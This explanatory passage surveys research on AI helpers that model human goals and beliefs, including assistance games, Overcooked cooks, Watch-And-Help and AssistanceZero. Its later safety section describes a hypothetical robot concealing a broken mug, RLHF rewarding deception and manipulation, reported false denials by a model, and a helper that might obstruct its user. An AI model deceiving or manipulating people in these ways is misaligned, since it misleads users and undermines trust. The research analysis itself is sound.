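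An example from the paper shows how a person can benefit from teaching a robot her preferences. She can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, and the robot initially considers every preference equally likely. If she considers only the value of her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot can tell only that she prefers paperclips, so it estimates that she values each at 0.75 on average, and it makes 90 of them, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth only 1, but a robot that expects to be taught infers that she has no strong preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

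An observer that assumes people always do what is best for themselves at that moment would not expect them to teach. But expecting to be taught is also risky. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two mismatched pairs. In one, the robot expects teaching, but the person is just doing the task. In the other, the person teaches, but the robot doesn't expect it. The paper proves that the second pair does better in any game with a shared payoff. This gives engineers some reason to choose the simpler model of the user's mind when they don't know how users will behave.

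In this definition, both players can see the current situation and only the goal is hidden, so Ana would always know where her mug is. To describe her kitchen, an engineer has to add what Ana has and hasn't seen.

### Should the robot speak up?

With that addition, the robot can decide whether to tell Ana about the mug as she walks to the cupboard. Suppose interrupting her has a value of –1, and the information has a value of 5 if she wants the mug and is wrong about where it is, and 0 otherwise. If p is the probability that she both wants the mug and is wrong about where it is, the average value of speaking is 5p – 1, so the robot should speak whenever p is above 0.2.

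In the earlier calculation, p was 0.57 if Ana missed the move, so speaking gains 1.85 and the robot should speak. If she saw the move, p was about 0.12, so speaking loses 0.42 and the robot should stay silent. Her walk is the same in both cases, so the right choice depends on what she saw earlier. A robot that assumes she shares its beliefs about the room would never speak, because it would never expect her to be mistaken.

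But a robot that always speaks would also do quite well. If Ana misses half of all moves, it gains 0.71 on average, compared with 0.93 for the robot that models her beliefs. The model helps more when interruptions are more disruptive. If Ana is on the phone and each interruption subtracts 2, the robot that always speaks loses 0.29 on average, while the one with the model still gains 0.43 by speaking only when she missed the move.

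Researchers therefore need to measure unnecessary talk as well as useful help. *GOMA* (2024) tests a household assistant that decides when to communicate. Twelve people rated whether the assistant was helpful, understood their goal, communicated usefully, and communicated more than necessary.

The robot could also ask Ana what she is looking for. CLIPS cannot plan such questions, because it chooses each action as if it were about to learn the goal for certain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that future versions should take into account which actions would reveal more about what the person wants.

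### Cooking with human partners

In the video game Overcooked, players cook and serve meals together in an awkwardly arranged kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version in which two players put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it, and both receive the same points. The researchers chose a cooperative game because wrong expectations about the other player matter more there. A partner's unexpected mistake can ruin your plan, whereas an opponent's unexpected mistake in a two-player contest helps you.

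Researchers trained some AI cooks for a cooking game only with other AI cooks. Another cook practised with a network that had learned to imitate people from recordings of their play. Sixty people then each played with one kind of cook in five kitchens. The cook that had practised with the human imitation scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant.

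The cook trained with the imitation also seemed to adapt better. In one kitchen it used both pots, while cooks that had practised with copies of themselves used only the top one and stood waiting for its soup as the person filled the bottom one.

This gain came from predicting behaviour. The imitation model predicts a probable next move directly from the state of the kitchen, without representing beliefs or desires. Both players can see the whole kitchen and want to deliver soup, so a model of beliefs could add little.

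The cook may have benefited simply from practising with a less predictable partner. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but Strouse, McKee and colleagues later found in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) that varied practice partners could be enough. They trained 32 cooks separately, each with copies of itself, and saved versions of each at beginner, intermediate and expert level. Then they trained a new cook to work with all 96 versions.

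In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute rounds with different cooks. They delivered more soup with the new cook, and preferred working with it, than with a cook trained with an imitation of a human player. The imitation had learned from about a third as much human play per kitchen as Carroll's, although Strouse and colleagues found that it performed comparably overall. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me". A program can evidently give people this impression even if nobody designed it to represent what they know.

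*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) also got good results by preparing an AI cook for partners with different habits, such as which way they walk around the kitchen. In one kitchen, tested with 25 people, the AI cook scored slightly higher on average than an expert human partner.

These successes depended on everyone wanting the same thing. Strouse and colleagues point out that their method needs a known, fixed reward and does not learn people's preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows how the method can fail when partners have their own preferences, using kitchens where players can cook onions or tomatoes. A cook trained by Strouse's method ignored a partner who was collecting only tomatoes and added onions, which made the soup worthless. To help, the cook needed to recognise what its partner was trying to make.

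### When the helper has to find out the goal

Two other experiments with people hid the goal from the helper. In the first, *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021), a helper watches a simulated resident do a household task once and infers her goal, such as putting two plates and a wine glass on the dinner table. It then helps her reach the same goal in a different flat. On new goals, the helper's inferences were far better than chance. It found 96 per cent of the parts of a goal, and 85 per cent of the parts it named were correct.

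The most useful comparison in *Watch-And-Help* is between helpers with the same planner but different goals. A helper that inferred the simulated resident's goals made her faster. One given random goals often undid her work, and their aims conflicted in 40 per cent of attempts. Twelve people then took the resident's place in 90 trials with three kinds of helper. The helpers ranked in the same order as before, and people's ratings agreed with the measured results. People coped better than the simulated resident with a helper that had the wrong goals, because they noticed the conflict and finished other parts of the task first.

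This is good evidence that inferring someone's goal helps and that acting on a wrong guess does harm, but it provides little evidence on whether inferring their beliefs helps. A helper could save the resident time by opening a cupboard and letting her see what was inside, but even a helper that acted at random sometimes did this. A helper could also mislead her by moving something while she was elsewhere, as Ana's flatmate does.

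Helping was less reliable with unfamiliar combinations of tasks, such as putting groceries away and washing dishes. The simulated resident finished 95.4 per cent of these tasks alone but 88.6 per cent with the best helper, though the pair finished sooner when they succeeded. One remedy is for the helper to keep revising its guess about the resident's goal. *NOPA* (2023) introduced a version of the test in which the helper infers the goal while it helps, and *MindZero* (2026) uses it to evaluate a newer way of inferring mental states.

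In the other experiment, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (*AssistanceZero*, 2025) made an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person can see the plan of a house, but the helper can't. The plan is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

The AI helper AssistanceZero uses what has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. In training, it uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves and learns from the results. Trial-and-error training that didn't separate prediction from choosing moves hardly worked. The best helper trained that way built about 7 per cent of the house for a simulated partner, while AssistanceZero built 27 per cent and reduced the partner's own building actions from 200 to 158.

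Sixteen people then built a house four times after a practice round, once alone and once with each of three helpers.

| Helper | Average helpfulness rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate a human helper | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it built walls too tall, a person could break one block and it would remove the other excess blocks.

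AssistanceZero models a desire, because it predicts what finished house the person wants. The study doesn't show how much that prediction helped, since the weaker methods also lacked AssistanceZero's search and its predictions of people's actions. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training, AssistanceZero did just as well. It could therefore act without using its predictions at each step, though its network may still have represented the goal.

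Predicting behaviour accurately also mattered, and near-perfect rationality was a poor model of these players. Simulated builders trained to finish the house built at least 96 per cent of it in five minutes, while people built 42 per cent. Helpers that practised with those builders did worst when paired with other simulated partners. The final helper practised with a model that combined imitation of real players with planning. That model built 44 per cent of the house in five minutes. The helper did not need to represent false beliefs, because the person could always see both the plan and the building site.

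### Advising a team

DARPA's ASIST programme (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams) came closer to testing beliefs. It aimed to build AI that infers the goals and beliefs of human partners, predicts what they will need and steps in at the right moment (Elliott and Sandberg, 2021, *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams*). This matters because members of good teams align their understanding of the situation, according to DARPA's *ASIST* page. An AI adviser might help by noticing where members' understanding differs.

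Arizona State University worked with the company Aptima on the four-year programme, according to ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024). In the university's main experiment, teams of three people with different roles carried out a search-and-rescue mission in Minecraft while an AI adviser sent them messages. Each person had to gather information, so one could easily be unaware of something that another knew.

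*Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* reports some evidence that AI advisers improved team performance, but also some bad effects from the way they gave advice and tried to motivate people. *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* examines which features of the advisers' messages may help or hinder a team. An adviser can be right about what someone needs and still interrupt at a bad time or annoy them.

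It is also hard to attribute any improvement to understanding individual minds. One adviser built for the same testbed did not observe or model the players directly. It tracked measures of teamwork that other programs computed from events, and based its advice on them. An adviser like this could detect that a team was coordinating badly without representing what each player believed. A simple reminder to share information might have some of the same effect.

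### Does better understanding make AI safer?

An AI that understands people may still not treat them well. A robot can use inverse planning to estimate that Ana wants her mug and is wrong about where it is, but inverse planning gives the robot no reason to tell her. In an assistance game, that reason comes from the shared reward, which the designers have to supply separately.

Suppose the robot was rewarded in training for keeping Ana pleased, and it has broken her mug. If she was out at the time and now walks to the cupboard, there is a 0.95 probability that she thinks the mug is inside. An honest robot would use that estimate to decide to tell her, but this one could use it to conclude that she doesn't suspect anything yet and that it has time to hide the pieces.

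Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this can reward deception and manipulation, because people can be fooled into rating unhelpful actions highly. They cite a 2025 study by Williams and colleagues on targeted manipulation by language models trained on user feedback. To target people, a system has to distinguish those it can manipulate from those it can't, and a better model of their minds would help it do so.

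Evidence from 2026 also shows that understanding others and behaving well are separate. Claude Fable 5.1's false denials in the robot simulations described earlier were failures of honesty, and a better model of other people would not have fixed them. The agents that Juneja and colleagues tested struggled to coordinate even when they could answer questions about what their partners knew, but this is not evidence that the agents were indifferent or deceitful.

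Inferring people's mental states can be intrusive even when nobody is deceived. In their review of mental world models, Liu and colleagues describe smart glasses that judge a user's emotions from tone of voice and facial expression to tailor recommendations. The user may never have chosen to reveal those feelings. The risks listed in the review include leaks of private information and people treating such systems as more human than they are. The review also includes both empathy and deception among the behaviours that a mental world model makes possible.

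In an assistance game, the helper's reward depends on what the person really wants, so pleasing her with a false report gains it nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models this way, with a second model judging whether the user's task was done. A helper trained like this might ask more questions and look for mistakes that the user would miss. But the designers would have to rely on the second model's judgments, and the helper could still learn to exploit its errors. This problem hardly arose in Minecraft, because the program could compare every block with the plan.

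Small changes to the reward matter too. When one of their early helpers barely built anything, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding it only for its own building. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such a helper may gain by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it can place them itself. It could do this even if it understood exactly which house the person wanted.

A helper that serves its user faithfully can still be dangerous to others. Strouse and colleagues point out that nothing in their method prevents an agent from helping a partner who wants to hurt someone. An agent that understood that partner better would give more effective help.

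### Helpers that know too little

AI that doesn't account for people's minds can also cause harm, so engineers should not necessarily keep it ignorant of them. The household helper with random goals undid people's work, and the cook that ignored its partner's preference spoiled the soup, though neither was trying to cause harm. Juneja and colleagues warn that an agent that can't infer what people intend may take unsafe actions or disrupt the homes it is supposed to help in.

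Honesty also requires some understanding of belief. If the robot moves Ana's mug out of the cupboard while she is out, it leaves her with a false belief, whether or not it meant to. A robot that doesn't track what she has seen won't notice that it needs to tell her about the move. It can also mislead her with a true statement. If she asks whether the cupboard is unlocked and it answers only "yes", she will still think her mug is inside.

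An engineer can reduce the risk of intrusion by limiting what the robot infers. To help Ana find the mug, it needs to know which objects she has seen and where she last saw them. It doesn't need to guess her mood or predict what she might buy. A dishonest robot could still use the record of what she has seen to deceive her, because it shows what she doesn't know. Engineers can't prevent this without also removing the information that lets the robot recognize when to tell her where the mug is.
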